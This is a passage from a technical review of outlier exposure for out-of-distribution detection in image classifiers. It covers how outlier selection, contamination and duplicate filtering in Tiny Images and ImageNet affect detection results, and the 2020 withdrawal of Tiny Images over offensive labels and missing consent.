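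Chen and colleagues skip the hardest images because Tiny Images contains near-duplicates of CIFAR images, which are likely to be among the hardest. They call this method NTOM.

A second version, ATOM, also trains the network on adversarial outliers. For half of each batch, an algorithm searches for tiny pixel changes that lower the probability of the background class, and the network trains on the altered images.

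The best value of $q$ for ATOM depended on the ID data. With SVHN, which does not overlap with Tiny Images, starting from the hardest outliers worked best. With CIFAR-100, starting there led ATOM to accept 44.4% of ordinary OOD test images at 95% ID acceptance, compared with 32.3% for the chosen setting. Skipping the hardest eighth of the list would have lowered this to 26.9%, but Chen and colleagues had chosen $q$ on separate validation images.

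Chen and colleagues tested detectors on ordinary OOD images and on images that they had altered in a similar way to fool the detector. The figures are again the share of OOD images accepted at 95% ID acceptance:

| Method | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, altered | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 3.7% | 99.9% | 49.2% | 100.0% |
| Adversarial training, random outliers | 2.7% | 44.3% | 51.5% | 70.3% |
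| NTOM | 1.9% | 99.9% | 36.9% | 100.0% |
| ATOM | 1.7% | 20.6% | 32.3% | 38.7% |

Choosing harder outliers accounts for most of the gain on ordinary images. By itself, it gives no protection against altered images, but it makes adversarial training much more effective.

OE failed to detect 3.7% of OOD images on CIFAR-10 in this comparison and 8.5% in the one by Liu and colleagues, although both groups used Tiny Images and the same six test sets. Chen and colleagues used a DenseNet for this table, while Liu and colleagues used a Wide ResNet. This difference in OE's results is almost as large as the 5.2-point gain that Liu and colleagues reported for energy fine-tuning, so results from different papers are weak evidence of which loss is better.

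### What an ideal OE classifier learns

Bitterwolf and colleagues approached the question from theory. They considered an ideal classifier, one that reaches the lowest possible expected loss. Suppose that someone draws an image $x$ at random from a mixture of ID data and outliers. The probability that it came from the ID data is

$$p(i\mid x) = \frac{p(x\mid i)}{p(x\mid i) + \lambda\, p(x\mid o)}$$

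Here $p(x\mid i)$ and $p(x\mid o)$ measure how common images like $x$ are in the ID data and in the outlier set. The weight $\lambda$ on the outlier loss acts as the ratio of outliers to ID images in the mixture. If images like $x$ are four times as common in the ID data as in the outlier set, $p(i\mid x)$ is 0.8 for $\lambda = 1$ and 0.89 for $\lambda = 0.5$.

Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that the ideal OE classifier gives class $y$ the probability

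$$p^*(y\mid x) = p(i\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,i) + \frac{1 - p(i\mid x)}{K}$$

where $p(y\mid x,i)$ is the probability that $x$ belongs to class $y$ if it is an ID image, and $K$ is the number of classes. The output is a weighted average of the correct class probabilities and equal probabilities. The more likely the image is to be an outlier, the closer the output is to equal probabilities.

The proof takes one image at a time, because an ideal classifier can choose its probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_K$ for $x$ without affecting any other image. Apart from a constant factor, the expected loss at $x$ is

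$$-p(i\mid x)\sum_{k} p(k\mid x,i)\log q_k \;-\; \big(1-p(i\mid x)\big)\sum_{k}\tfrac{1}{K}\log q_k \;=\; -\sum_{k} s_k\log q_k$$

with $s_k = p(i\mid x)\,p(k\mid x,i) + (1-p(i\mid x))/K$. The numbers $s_k$ are never negative and sum to one, so the right-hand side is the cross-entropy between two probability distributions, $s$ and $q$. For a fixed $s$, it is smallest when $q = s$, which is the formula in the theorem.

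The MSP of this classifier therefore depends both on how likely the image is to be ID and on how clearly it belongs to one class. With ten classes, a blurred image that is certainly ID, but whose most likely class has a probability of only 0.5, scores 1 × 0.5 + 0 = 0.50. An image that clearly shows a ship, but is equally likely to have come from the ID data or the outlier set, scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5/10 = 0.55. OE gives the ship the higher score even though the blurred image is more likely to be ID.

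Bitterwolf and colleagues also describe a case where OE fails completely. A classifier has to name the country that issued a one-euro coin, but one side of the coin is the same in every country, so the best answer for a photograph of that side is equal probabilities for all countries. If the outliers are poker chips, the ideal OE classifier gives them equal probabilities too, so its MSP cannot separate photographs of that side from photographs of chips.

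### Why the energy and the background class recover p(i|x)

With a background class, the ideal classifier gives each of its $K+1$ labels the correct probability. The extra label marks only the outliers, so one minus its probability is exactly $p(i\mid x)$.

Energy training reaches the same ranking by a less obvious route. Adding a constant to every logit changes the energy but not the class probabilities, so an ideal network can minimise the energy loss and the classification loss independently. For an energy $E$ between the two margins, the expected energy loss at $x$ is

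$$p(i\mid x)\,(E-m_{\text{in}})^2 + \big(1-p(i\mid x)\big)(m_{\text{out}}-E)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $E = p(i\mid x)\,m_{\text{in}} + (1-p(i\mid x))\,m_{\text{out}}$, a weighted average of the margins. With margins of −23 and −5, an image that is certainly ID gets an energy of −23, and one with an even chance of being ID gets −14. The energy falls steadily as $p(i\mid x)$ rises, so both scores rank all images identically and give the same AUROC and FPR95.

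Ranking by $p(i\mid x)$ is optimal if the OOD images come from the same source as the outlier set. If they come from elsewhere, the class probabilities may add useful information. A network with a background class can also use these probabilities, by taking the highest one among its original $K$ classes as the score. The blurred image and the ship then tie at 0.50, and coins score higher than poker chips. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend this score as the safest option when the kind of OOD input is unknown.

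These results do not cover confidence control, whose outlier term is not a cross-entropy. For NTOM, $p(i\mid x)$ shifts during training because each round of selection changes the outliers the network trains on.

### Results with equal training

To test the theory, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained networks with the same architecture for 100 epochs, using the same batch sizes and $\lambda = 1$. They compared OE, a background class and a third method, in which a separate output of the classifier learns only to tell ID images from outliers. They used OpenImages, a large collection of photographs, as the outlier set because Tiny Images' creators no longer offered it. The figures below show the share of OOD images accepted when 95% of ID images are accepted, averaged over seven test sets for CIFAR-10 and six for CIFAR-100. Each figure is the mean of five training runs and is given with the standard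 deviation across runs.

| Training | Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OE | MSP | 15.5% ± 0.3 | 35.2% ± 0.8 |
| Background class | Probability of being ID | 19.2% ± 0.3 | 31.1% ± 0.4 |
| Background class | OE formula | 16.0% ± 0.6 | 35.6% ± 2.2 |
| Separate output | Probability of being ID | 20.5% ± 0.5 | 32.2% ± 0.2 |
| Separate output | OE formula | 16.4% ± 0.4 | 33.2% ± 0.6 |

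A classifier trained without outliers accepted 53.0% and 67.6% in a single run. "OE formula" means that Bitterwolf and colleagues combined the network's estimates of $p(i\mid x)$ and the class probabilities as in the theorem. With this score, the background-class network came within about half a point of OE on both datasets, despite its different loss. Over five combinations of ID data and outlier set, one of them with larger ImageNet photographs, the averages for all these methods were between 18.4% and 19.6%, compared with 60.8% without outliers.

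The choice of score mattered more than the choice of loss, and the averages understate its effect. When the CIFAR-10 network with a background class used only the probability of being ID as its score, it accepted 3.9% of SVHN house numbers, compared with 11.4% for OE. But it accepted 73.0% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 54.4% for OE, and its AUROC on them was 78.0% rather than 90.1%. The class probabilities are therefore worth using when near OOD inputs are the main concern.

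Energy fine-tuning accepted 18.6% on CIFAR-10 and 35.9% on CIFAR-100 in single runs. This comparison is less even because the network was trained on outliers for only ten epochs.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested networks that earlier groups had trained on Tiny Images and published. Here the average shares of OOD images accepted were:

| Published network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
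| OE | 8.3% | 34.9% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 9.0% | 33.0% |
| NTOM | 8.2% | 32.6% |
| ATOM | 7.8% | 34.6% |

Most of the large gains over OE had disappeared, partly because the test sets now included near-OOD images. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD data for a CIFAR-100 classifier, AUROC was 79.5% for OE, 77.4% for energy fine-tuning and only 62.4% for NTOM. Another reason is probably how the OE network was trained. Its test error on CIFAR-10 was 4.26%, the same figure Hendrycks and colleagues reported for OE trained with outliers from the start. Liu and colleagues had compared energy with the weaker, fine-tuned version.

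### How far the theory reaches

The theorems describe a network at the lowest possible expected loss, and Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that real training can approach that point infinitely slowly. In their experiments, a single network that estimated both the class probabilities and $p(i\mid x)$ did considerably better than two separate networks, although in theory the two setups are equivalent. With the same OE formula, the single network accepted 16.1% of OOD images on CIFAR-10 and 33.1% on CIFAR-100, while the separate networks accepted 21.4% and 41.9%. Training on both tasks together evidently helps a network learn useful features.

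A second experiment shows that methods equivalent in theory can perform very differently in practice. Some detectors estimate how probable an image is under the ID data. In theory, this is equivalent to training a network to tell ID images from uniform random noise, because the noise has the same density everywhere. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared two such density models with a noise detector, all trained on CIFAR-10. All three separated CIFAR-10 from noise perfectly, but their AUROCs for SVHN were 7%, 21% and 71%. Random noise practically never looks like a photograph, so the training did not determine how the networks would score other photographs.

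The same applies to OE wherever the outlier set has no similar images. If neither the ID data nor the outlier set contains anything like $x$, $p(i\mid x)$ is zero divided by zero, and the score depends on how the network generalises. OE is useful because networks trained on varied photographs generalise to unfamiliar kinds of image, but the theorem does not explain why they do.

The theorem does establish the target of the training, which depends on the outlier set. Bitterwolf and colleagues tried SVHN as the outlier set for CIFAR-10. The network's estimate of $p(i\mid x)$ separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN perfectly, but its average AUROC on the other test sets was 58.5%, little better than chance. Combining this estimate with the class probabilities raised the average to 90.2%.

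Replacing one broad outlier set with another also changes the target. For an unmistakable photograph of a cat, with $\lambda = 1$, if such photographs are half as common in the outlier set as in the ID data, $p(i\mid x)$ is 2/3 and the ideal OE score is 0.70. If the outlier set contains no cats, the ideal score is 1. Two researchers who run the same code with different outlier sets could therefore get different scores for the same cat, even if they train both networks perfectly. Tiny Images contains many cats that are not in CIFAR-10, so a network trained perfectly with it as the outlier set would be less than certain about ordinary cats.

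## Why in-distribution images are hard to remove from the outlier set

A cat photograph in Tiny Images that CIFAR-10's creators did not select can appear in training as an outlier. The OE loss then pushes the classifier towards a probability of 0.1 for every class, while the ordinary loss pushes it towards "cat" on very similar photographs in the training set. The presence of ID images in the outlier set is called contamination. Leakage is a different error, in which the outlier set contains images from the test OOD set. The classifier then trains on some of the images later used to score it, which inflates its results.

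The same leftover image can cause leakage or contamination, depending on which dataset is in-distribution. Suppose a copy of a CIFAR-100 test image remains in Tiny Images. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested against CIFAR-100, the copy is leakage and tends to raise AUROC. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, it is contamination and tends to reduce AUROC, because training lowers the classifier's confidence on an in-distribution image. Hendrycks and colleagues said they removed the CIFAR images from Tiny Images to prevent leakage.

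### Copies, altered copies and other pictures of the same thing

An outlier image can be an exact copy of an in-distribution image, a near-duplicate made by cropping, blurring, recolouring or adding text to the same photograph, or a different photograph of the same kind of thing, such as another cat on a sofa. Most of the overlap between Tiny Images and CIFAR-10 is of the third kind. Comparing pixels cannot find these images, because finding them requires identifying what each picture shows.

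OE filtered CIFAR images out of Tiny Images using a list of their positions. Tiny Images is a single file in which every image takes up 3,072 bytes, so an image can be identified by its position. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.tinyimages*, which credits the OE repository as the original implementation, loads a list of the CIFAR images' positions. If the next image is on the list, the program picks another position at random, without comparing any pixels.

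Excluding Tiny Images entries by their listed positions is fast and reliable, but it removes only the listed entries. Tiny Images still has repeats under different nouns. If a search engine returned the same photograph for "tabby" and "alley cat", the collection may contain it twice, and a list with only one of the positions leaves the other copy in. The same happens when a website reposts a photograph with a logo or at another size. Krizhevsky's CIFAR page offers a similar list for CIFAR-100, compiled by Sivan Sabato, with a zero for any image that did not come from Tiny Images. Such an image has no position to exclude, even if Tiny Images contains another copy.

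### Duplicates inside the CIFAR sets

Near-duplicates are hard to eliminate even from small, carefully selected datasets. In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler looked for CIFAR test images that also appear in the training set. They trained a small network on the training images and used its internal features to find each test image's nearest neighbour. One person then went through the pairs in order of distance and labelled each as an exact duplicate, a near-duplicate, very similar or different, stopping after labelling 20 pairs in a row as different.

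| Test set | Duplicates in the training set | Duplicates within the test set | Share of test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 286 | 39 | 3.25% |
| CIFAR-100 | 891 | 104 | About 10% |

Most of these were near-duplicates. CIFAR-10 had no exact duplicates, so its creators' pixel comparison had evidently caught the exact copies but missed many altered ones. Barz and Denzler suspect that CIFAR-100 has more duplicates because its classes are narrower, and 500 different pictures of maple trees are harder to find than 5,000 different pictures of birds. The count also depends on how similar two images must be to count as duplicates. Recht and colleagues had mentioned a figure of 8% for CIFAR-10, more than twice Barz and Denzler's.

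Classifiers make fewer errors on test images that duplicate training images. A ResNet-110 network misclassified none of the CIFAR-10 test images that had a duplicate in the training set, compared with 5.26% of the whole test set. For CIFAR-100, the error rate was 2.9% on the duplicates and 26.05% on the whole test set. Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images to create the ciFAIR datasets. Error rates rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100, but the ranking of the networks hardly changed.

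The new images in ciFAIR came from Tiny Images, as did the roughly 2,000 in the CIFAR-10 test set that Recht and colleagues built. A list of the original CIFAR images' positions in Tiny Images includes neither group. Anyone who filters the outlier set with that list and then tests on one of these newer sets may train the classifier to be unsure about images that later count as ID.

### Searching Tiny Images for near-duplicates

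Comparing pixels is the obvious way to find altered copies. The usual measure is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding colour values, of which there are 3,072 per image. With colour values between 0 and 1, the distance is 0 for identical images and about 55.4 between a black image and a white one.

For *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) wanted extra training images for CIFAR-10 and had to exclude any test images. Following Recht and colleagues, they treated any image within a distance of 2000/255, or about 7.84, of a CIFAR-10 test image as a near-duplicate. This cutoff allows a typical difference of 36 brightness levels out of 255 at each colour value. They inspected pairs beyond the cutoff and confirmed that the images were substantially different.

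They could accept losing some unrelated images, so they did not need to know how many fell inside the cutoff. Augustin and Hein (2020), in *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting*, found that 65,807,640 of the 79,302,017 images remained. The rule had discarded about 13.5 million images to remove duplicates of 10,000 test images, or about 1,350 for each test image. Almost none of the discarded images that Augustin and Hein inspected were duplicates. Many were nearly a single colour or had little variation.

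Pixel distance can be small between unrelated pictures if both are plain. A grey image with every value at 0.5 and one with every value at 0.6 are only 5.5 apart, so the rule treats them as duplicates, even if they contain different faint objects. The distance can also be large between two copies of the same picture. An image of black and white stripes one pixel wide is at the maximum distance of 55.4 from a copy shifted sideways by one pixel.

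Losing 13.5 million images would not leave OE short of outliers, since 50,000 had been nearly enough. But the losses are concentrated in nearly empty images, such as blank skies and plain backgrounds. A classifier trained on the remainder would have few of these among its outliers and might handle them less well, though nobody appears to have measured this.

Augustin and Hein also checked the OE filter. It had left exact copies of CIFAR-100 test images and near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 test images in the outlier set. They noted that this should not improve classification accuracy but might affect the measured AUROC between the two CIFAR sets. Their own procedure had several steps:

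1. They removed every image within a distance of 3.0 of a CIFAR test image. Most such pairs were real duplicates, with some false matches among single-colour images.
2. They collected the images whose nearest CIFAR test image was between 3.0 and 7.84 away and compared each with that neighbour using two measures closer to human vision. They removed an image only if both measures indicated a match.
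3. They removed everything on the OE list, which includes the exact copies of training images.
4. For CIFAR-10 classifiers, they also removed duplicates of the newer test set by Recht and colleagues.

One of the measures in the second step was learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS). It passes both images through a trained neural network and adds up the differences between their internal features, with weights fitted to human judgements. Identical images score 0, and Augustin and Hein required a score below 0.025. The other was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the images one small window at a time:

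$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,z)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_z+c_1)(2\sigma_{xz}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_z^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_z^2+c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average brightness in the window, $\sigma^2$ is the variance, $\sigma_{xz}$ is the covariance between the two images, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that keep the denominator away from zero. The final score is the average over all windows and equals 1 for identical images. Augustin and Hein required $1-\mathrm{SSIM}$ to be below 0.4. Brightening a photograph slightly changes every pixel but preserves the pattern of light and dark, so SSIM remains high.

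These measures are too slow for a full search. Matching 79 million images against the 20,000 CIFAR test images would require about 1.6 trillion comparisons, so Augustin and Hein first used pixel distance to narrow down the candidates.

The filtering removed about 24,000 duplicates of CIFAR-10 test images and 60,000 of CIFAR-100 test images. The duplicates included altered copies that were blurred, slightly shifted or recoloured, or had added text or logos. In total, the filtering removed about 190,000 images and kept 79.1 million. Some of the removed images were not duplicates, but no CIFAR test image could be found among those that remained.

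The counts presumably include each test image's own entry in Tiny Images. That would leave roughly 14,000 extra copies for CIFAR-10 (an average of 1.4 per test image) and 50,000 for CIFAR-100 (an average of 5). Narrower classes again seem to have more duplicates.

By a rough calculation, these copies are unlikely to explain most of the 5.4-point gain in AUROC against CIFAR-100 reported in 2018. OE fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 used about a million outliers, or 1.3% of Tiny Images. On average, this would include about 630 of the 50,000 extra copies of CIFAR-100 test images, affecting at most 6.3% of the 10,000 test images. If the affected images were otherwise as hard to detect as the rest, and training on a copy made detection perfect, leakage would account for about 0.4 points of the gain. The risk is greater when training lasts longer and uses more of the collection.

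Augustin and Hein searched for near-duplicates of test images but not of training images. CIFAR-10's creators chose the test images at random within each class, so training images should have about as many extra copies each. At 1.4 per image, the 50,000 training images would have around 70,000 extra copies, or just under 0.1% of Tiny Images.

### Other cats and trucks

Tiny Images contains far more new pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes than near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 images. Augustin and Hein trained a classifier to find these pictures, with a strict confidence threshold for each class. By the third round of training, about 963,000 images met the thresholds, or 1.2% of Tiny Images. Counting by search word gives a similar order of magnitude. Carmon and colleagues report that 78,712,306 images have search words that do not occur in CIFAR-10, which leaves about 590,000 images with search words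 that do.

Both figures are rough estimates. Many images filed under "cat" do not show a cat, and cats appear under unrelated words. The classifier also put some trains and buses in the "truck" class, and its strict thresholds must have excluded some real trucks. Still, both figures suggest that roughly one image in a hundred shows something from a CIFAR-10 class.

A researcher could use such a classifier to filter the outlier set. The network Carmon and colleagues used to select images distinguished CIFAR-10 from Tiny Images with 93.8% accuracy. If its errors were equally common in both groups, it would miss about 60,000 of the 963,000 relevant images and wrongly discard 4.8 million others. The discarded images would mostly resemble the CIFAR-10 classes without belonging to them, and are probably among the most useful outliers for near-OOD detection. A looser filter would keep more of them,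 but it would also leave more images of CIFAR-10 classes in the outlier set.

Even a human checker would need a rule for borderline cases. Augustin and Hein used CIFAR-100 as a source of images unrelated to CIFAR-10, but first removed its buses and pickup trucks because they can be confused with CIFAR-10's automobiles and trucks. For 300K Random Images, Hendrycks and colleagues later removed the CIFAR images and other pictures of the CIFAR classes.

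Contamination of about 1% did not prevent OE from working. Augustin and Hein trained a ResNet-50 with an OE loss on Tiny Images after removing duplicates but leaving in other images of cats and trucks. For CIFAR-10, average AUROC over five test sets was 99.0%, compared with 92.7% for a network trained without outliers. Test error was also lower, at 3.19% compared with 3.89%, although with a larger network OE raised it from 1.51% to 1.72%.

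They then used the classifier to select up to 25,000 Tiny Images pictures per class, gave them class labels instead of treating them as outliers, and trained a new network. On CIFAR-10, average AUROC rose only to 99.2%, while test error fell to 2.15%. On CIFAR-100, AUROC rose from 91.8% to 93.4%. The new network also had softer targets for the remaining outliers, so relabelling may not account for the whole change. Still, if contamination had seriously harmed detection on CIFAR-10, one would expect a larger improvement.

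### The effect on an ideal classifier

The formula for the ideal OE classifier shows how the effect grows with the amount of contamination. Augustin and Hein proved a version of this formula with an outlier weight of 1. The theoretical calculation below uses the original weight of 0.5.

Suppose that a share $e$ of the outliers come from exactly the same distribution as the ID data and the rest are unrelated images. Then

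$$p(x\mid o) = e\,p(x\mid i) + (1-e)\,p(x\mid u)$$

where $p(x\mid u)$ measures how common images like $x$ are among the unrelated outliers. Writing $t(x)$ for the ratio $p(x\mid u)/p(x\mid i)$, the probability that an image is ID becomes

$$p(i\mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + 0.5\,\big[e + (1-e)\,t(x)\big]}$$

For a clear photograph of a cat that resembles none of the unrelated outliers, $t(x)$ is zero and $p(i\mid x)$ is $1/(1+0.5e)$. The ideal classifier gives "cat" this probability plus an equal share of the remainder, which adds up to

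$$\frac{1 + 0.5e/K}{1 + 0.5e}$$

With ten classes, the results are:

| Share of contaminated outliers | Ideal top probability on a clear ID image |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.996 |
| 0.1 | 0.957 |
| 0.5 | 0.820 |

Lower confidence does not by itself make detection worse, because AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores. For any fixed $e$ below 1, $p(i\mid x)$ falls as $t(x)$ rises, so images keep the same order as they would with a clean outlier set, and both metrics stay the same. Each image's most probable class also stays the same, as Augustin and Hein point out, so the ideal classifier loses no accuracy.

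The MSP lacks this guarantee because it also depends on how clearly an image belongs to one class. For example, a blurred ID image with $t(x)=0$ might have a probability of 0.5 for its most likely class, while a clear picture of a ship might be three times as common among the unrelated outliers as in the ID data. With a clean outlier set, the blurred image has the higher MSP, at 0.50 compared with 0.46 for the ship. With $e = 0.5$, the blurred image's MSP falls to 0.42, while the ship's rises to 0.55 because fewer of the outliers are now unrelated images like it.

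If contamination favours some classes, even the ranking by $p(i\mid x)$ fails. Suppose 10% of the outliers are cats like those in CIFAR-10 and none show the other nine classes. Cats also make up 10% of the ID data, so each cat picture is equally common in both sets and $p(i\mid x)$ is $1/(1+0.5)$, or 0.667. An unfamiliar image that is equally common in the ID data and among the unrelated outliers has a $p(i\mid x)$ of $1/(1+0.5\times 0.9)$, or 0.690, so it ranks as more familiar than any cat.

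If all OOD test images were like this one and all ID images were clear, AUROC would fall from 100% to 90%, because the detector would rank every cat as more outlier-like than every OOD image. To accept 95% of the ID images, it would have to accept half the cats and therefore every OOD image.

The contamination in Tiny Images is very uneven. Augustin and Hein's classifier found almost 29 times as many automobiles as frogs. If pictures within a class are distributed alike in both collections, these counts give the following ideal probabilities for clear images:

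| CIFAR-10 class | Pictures found in Tiny Images | Ideal top probability |
|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 332,256 | 0.981 |
| Horse | 134,020 | 0.992 |
| Cat | 52,006 | 0.997 |
| Frog | 11,576 | 0.999 |

An ideal classifier would thus be slightly less confident about automobiles than about frogs, but nearly certain about both. This fits OE's good results with Tiny Images on CIFAR-10. The effect is larger for CIFAR-100, where each class makes up 1% of the ID data instead of 10%. With 52,006 pictures in the outlier set, a CIFAR-100 class would have an ideal top probability of about 0.97, compared with 0.997 for cats in CIFAR-10.

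Selecting harder outliers also increases contamination. Of the 400,000 images that Chen and colleagues drew from Tiny Images before each epoch, about 4,900 would show a CIFAR-10 class. Most of these would probably be among the hardest outliers, so training on the hardest 100,000 could raise contamination from 1.2% to almost 5%. They skipped the hardest 50,000, which avoided much of this contamination. Later methods were designed to tolerate outlier sets with far more ID images.

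### Overlapping classes in ImageNet

Hendrycks and colleagues removed ImageNet-1K, the standard 1,000-class benchmark, from their ImageNet-22K outliers, again to keep the outliers separate from a test OOD set. When Places365 was the ID dataset, they did not intend this step to remove images of its scene classes, even though ImageNet's human-checked labels might seem to make removing ID classes easy.

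Removing classes by name does not reliably remove the ID classes from the outlier set when they come from ImageNet-1K. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, which arranges nouns from broad to narrow. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) explain in *In or Out?* that no ImageNet-1K class contains another, but the remaining classes of ImageNet-21K, a version of the same collection, may be broader or narrower than an ImageNet-1K class. For example, removing "quail" leaves "bobwhite quail" in place, and removing "organ" leaves "organ pipe".

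A program could follow the links in WordNet and remove these related classes too, but some overlapping classes aren't linked. "Police dog" is neither above nor below any other dog class in the hierarchy, although most of its pictures show German shepherds, which have their own class in ImageNet-1K. "Alley cat" also overlaps with the cat classes without being linked to them.

Bitterwolf and colleagues call this categorical contamination, because the label itself describes something in an ID class. Incidental contamination occurs when the label is unrelated but the picture contains an ID object. Pictures of table knives often include a plate, and pictures labelled "striped" often show a zebra. Plates and zebras both have ImageNet-1K classes, but no filter based on labels would remove these pictures.

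To find out how common the problem is, they examined 400 random images from each of twelve test OOD sets for ImageNet-1K. They counted an image as ID if any object from the 1,000 classes was visible, even in the background, and ignored unclear cases.

| Test OOD set | Source of the images | Images with an ID object |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Places365 | 59.5% |
| Species | iNaturalist | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K | 53.4% |
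| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K | 41.6% |
| COOD | ImageNet-21K | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | ImageNet-21K | 32.1% |
| 360 open-set classes | An earlier ImageNet benchmark | 26.9% |
| Textures | Photographs of 47 patterns | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K | 20.2% |
| Textures, four patterns removed | Photographs of 43 patterns | 20.0% |
| OpenImage-O | OpenImages | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | iNaturalist | 2.5% |

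With samples of 400, the larger percentages could be off by about five points. OpenImage-O did much better than most, probably because people checked its images individually.

Several of these test sets were made in much the same way as the ImageNet-22K outlier set. ImageNet-1K-OOD, for example, consists of 1,000 classes drawn at random from ImageNet-21K after excluding those in ImageNet-1K, and almost a third of its images still contained an ID object. An outlier set made this way for an ImageNet-1K classifier would probably have a similar share of such images.

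If that contamination had exactly the same distribution as the ID data, the ideal top probability on a clear ID image would be about 0.86. The real effect is probably smaller on average, because an image with a plate in the background differs from a typical training image of a plate. The effect would also vary by class, since some classes have many close relatives in WordNet and others have none.

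ID objects in a test OOD set also distort the scores. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of an empty desert road with a pole beside it. A strong Vision Transformer classifier recognises the pole, an ImageNet-1K class, with high confidence, and the benchmark counts this as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 misses the pole and has low confidence, so the benchmark counts the image as correctly detected OOD.

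If 57% of the images in Species are actually ID, a perfect detector that accepts 95% of ID images would appear to wrongly accept about 54% of the dataset. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the Species images counted as errors contained an ID object. Removing such images widened the gap between methods. The error rate on Species fell by 25.6% for the MSP and by 33.2% for the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's internal features are from those of the known classes.

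With OE, researchers cannot detect in-distribution images in the outlier set from benchmark results if the test OOD set has the same flaw. For example, a classifier trained with pictures of bobwhite quail as outliers learns to be less confident about quail, a class it should know. If the benchmark also treats bobwhite quail as OOD, this lower confidence raises the reported AUROC even though the classifier has become worse at recognising quail.

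Bitterwolf and colleagues built a cleaner test set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They first checked each candidate class against WordNet definitions, species lists and Wikipedia, and rejected it if it matched any of the words for an ImageNet-1K class. For example, they rejected the Sumatran orangutan because the words for one ImageNet-1K class include "orangutan", even though the scientific name given for that class refers only to the Bornean species.

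They then looked at every image themselves. The program displayed a classifier's five most likely ImageNet-1K classes next to each image, because nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind. They removed an image if any part of an in-distribution object was visible or if they could not decide.

Some of the remaining classes are still very hard. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, the best detector tested also accepted 84% of the donuts and 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which it tended to confuse with bagels and sea lions respectively. A classifier trained on ImageNet-21K correctly identified 92% of those seals as fur seals, so the images contain enough information to tell the animals apart.

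*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes two hand-selected test sets, NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, as reliable benchmarks. ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that building a clean and challenging OOD set requires manual checking, because an automatic filter would need a detector that already solves the problem. Outlier sets have the same difficulty, although they can tolerate some errors. At five seconds per image, one person could check 50,000 outliers in about 70 hours, but would need more than twelve years without a break to check all of Tiny Images.

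## June 2020: the withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

For twelve years, nobody audited Tiny Images for offensive content. In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) found racist and misogynistic slurs among the nouns used as the collection's labels. By the end of June 2020, its creators had taken it offline permanently and asked anyone with a copy to delete it.

### What the audit found

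Most of Prabhu and Birhane's paper is about ImageNet. For Tiny Images, they listed 75,846 nouns with the number of images under each, and plotted the counts for some offensive ones. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reports nearly 2,000 images under a single racial slur and mentions the labels "rape suspect" and "child molester". The people in these pictures had merely turned up in an image search. The Register, a technology news site, showed some of the pictures under a sexual slur, including pornography, an ordinary portrait, and a mother holding her baby next to Santa.

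The slurs came from WordNet. According to *Tiny Images, Outsized Biases*, a newsletter article on the withdrawal, psychologists and linguists at Princeton began compiling this database of English in 1985, and it includes racial and gender-based slurs. Torralba and colleagues sent its nouns to image search engines automatically, which turned each slur from a dictionary entry into a category of pictures, many of them of people. In a passage of The Register's report reposted on Seenthis, Torralba says the group copied 53,464 nouns directly from WordNet and relied on the filters that search engines offered at the time. The group's original paper gives a much higher count, 75,062, but the difference doesn't affect his explanation.

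Prabhu and Birhane also objected that the people in the images had not consented to being included. Torralba and colleagues had themselves estimated that 23% of the images, or about 18 million, contain people. Prabhu and Birhane put the number of images obtained with consent at zero, both for Tiny Images and for ImageNet, OpenImages and Places. OE researchers have also used those three datasets, so replacing Tiny Images with one of them does not answer this objection.

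Some accounts of the audit confuse Tiny Images with ImageNet. VentureBeat and *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (Biderman and Scheirer, 2020) report that Tiny Images contained photographs taken up women's skirts without consent, but Prabhu and Birhane documented such photographs only in ImageNet. They used a nudity classifier to shortlist about 7,000 images from classes such as "bikini" and "miniskirt", and five volunteers unanimously judged that 61 of them were pornographic, voyeuristic or showed exposed private parts. Tiny Images may well contain similar photographs, since nobody screened it, but the audit did not establish that.

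### The creators' statement

In the last days of June, The Register contacted MIT about the findings. Torralba replied that his laboratory had not known about the offensive images and labels, and that "we should have manually screened them". He also said the dataset was offline so that the offending images and categories could be removed, which suggested that it might return.

He, Freeman and Fergus ruled this out in a statement published on Monday 29 June. In the text reproduced by The Next Web (2020), they apologised and attributed the derogatory categories to automated collection based on WordNet nouns. They argued that the dataset was too large to inspect by hand, and that even a complete inspection would not guarantee a clean dataset because people could have difficulty recognising what a 32 by 32 pixel image shows. They withdrew the dataset permanently and asked researchers to stop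 using it and to delete any downloaded copies. They added that offensive images and derogatory terms alienate people whom the field is trying to include.

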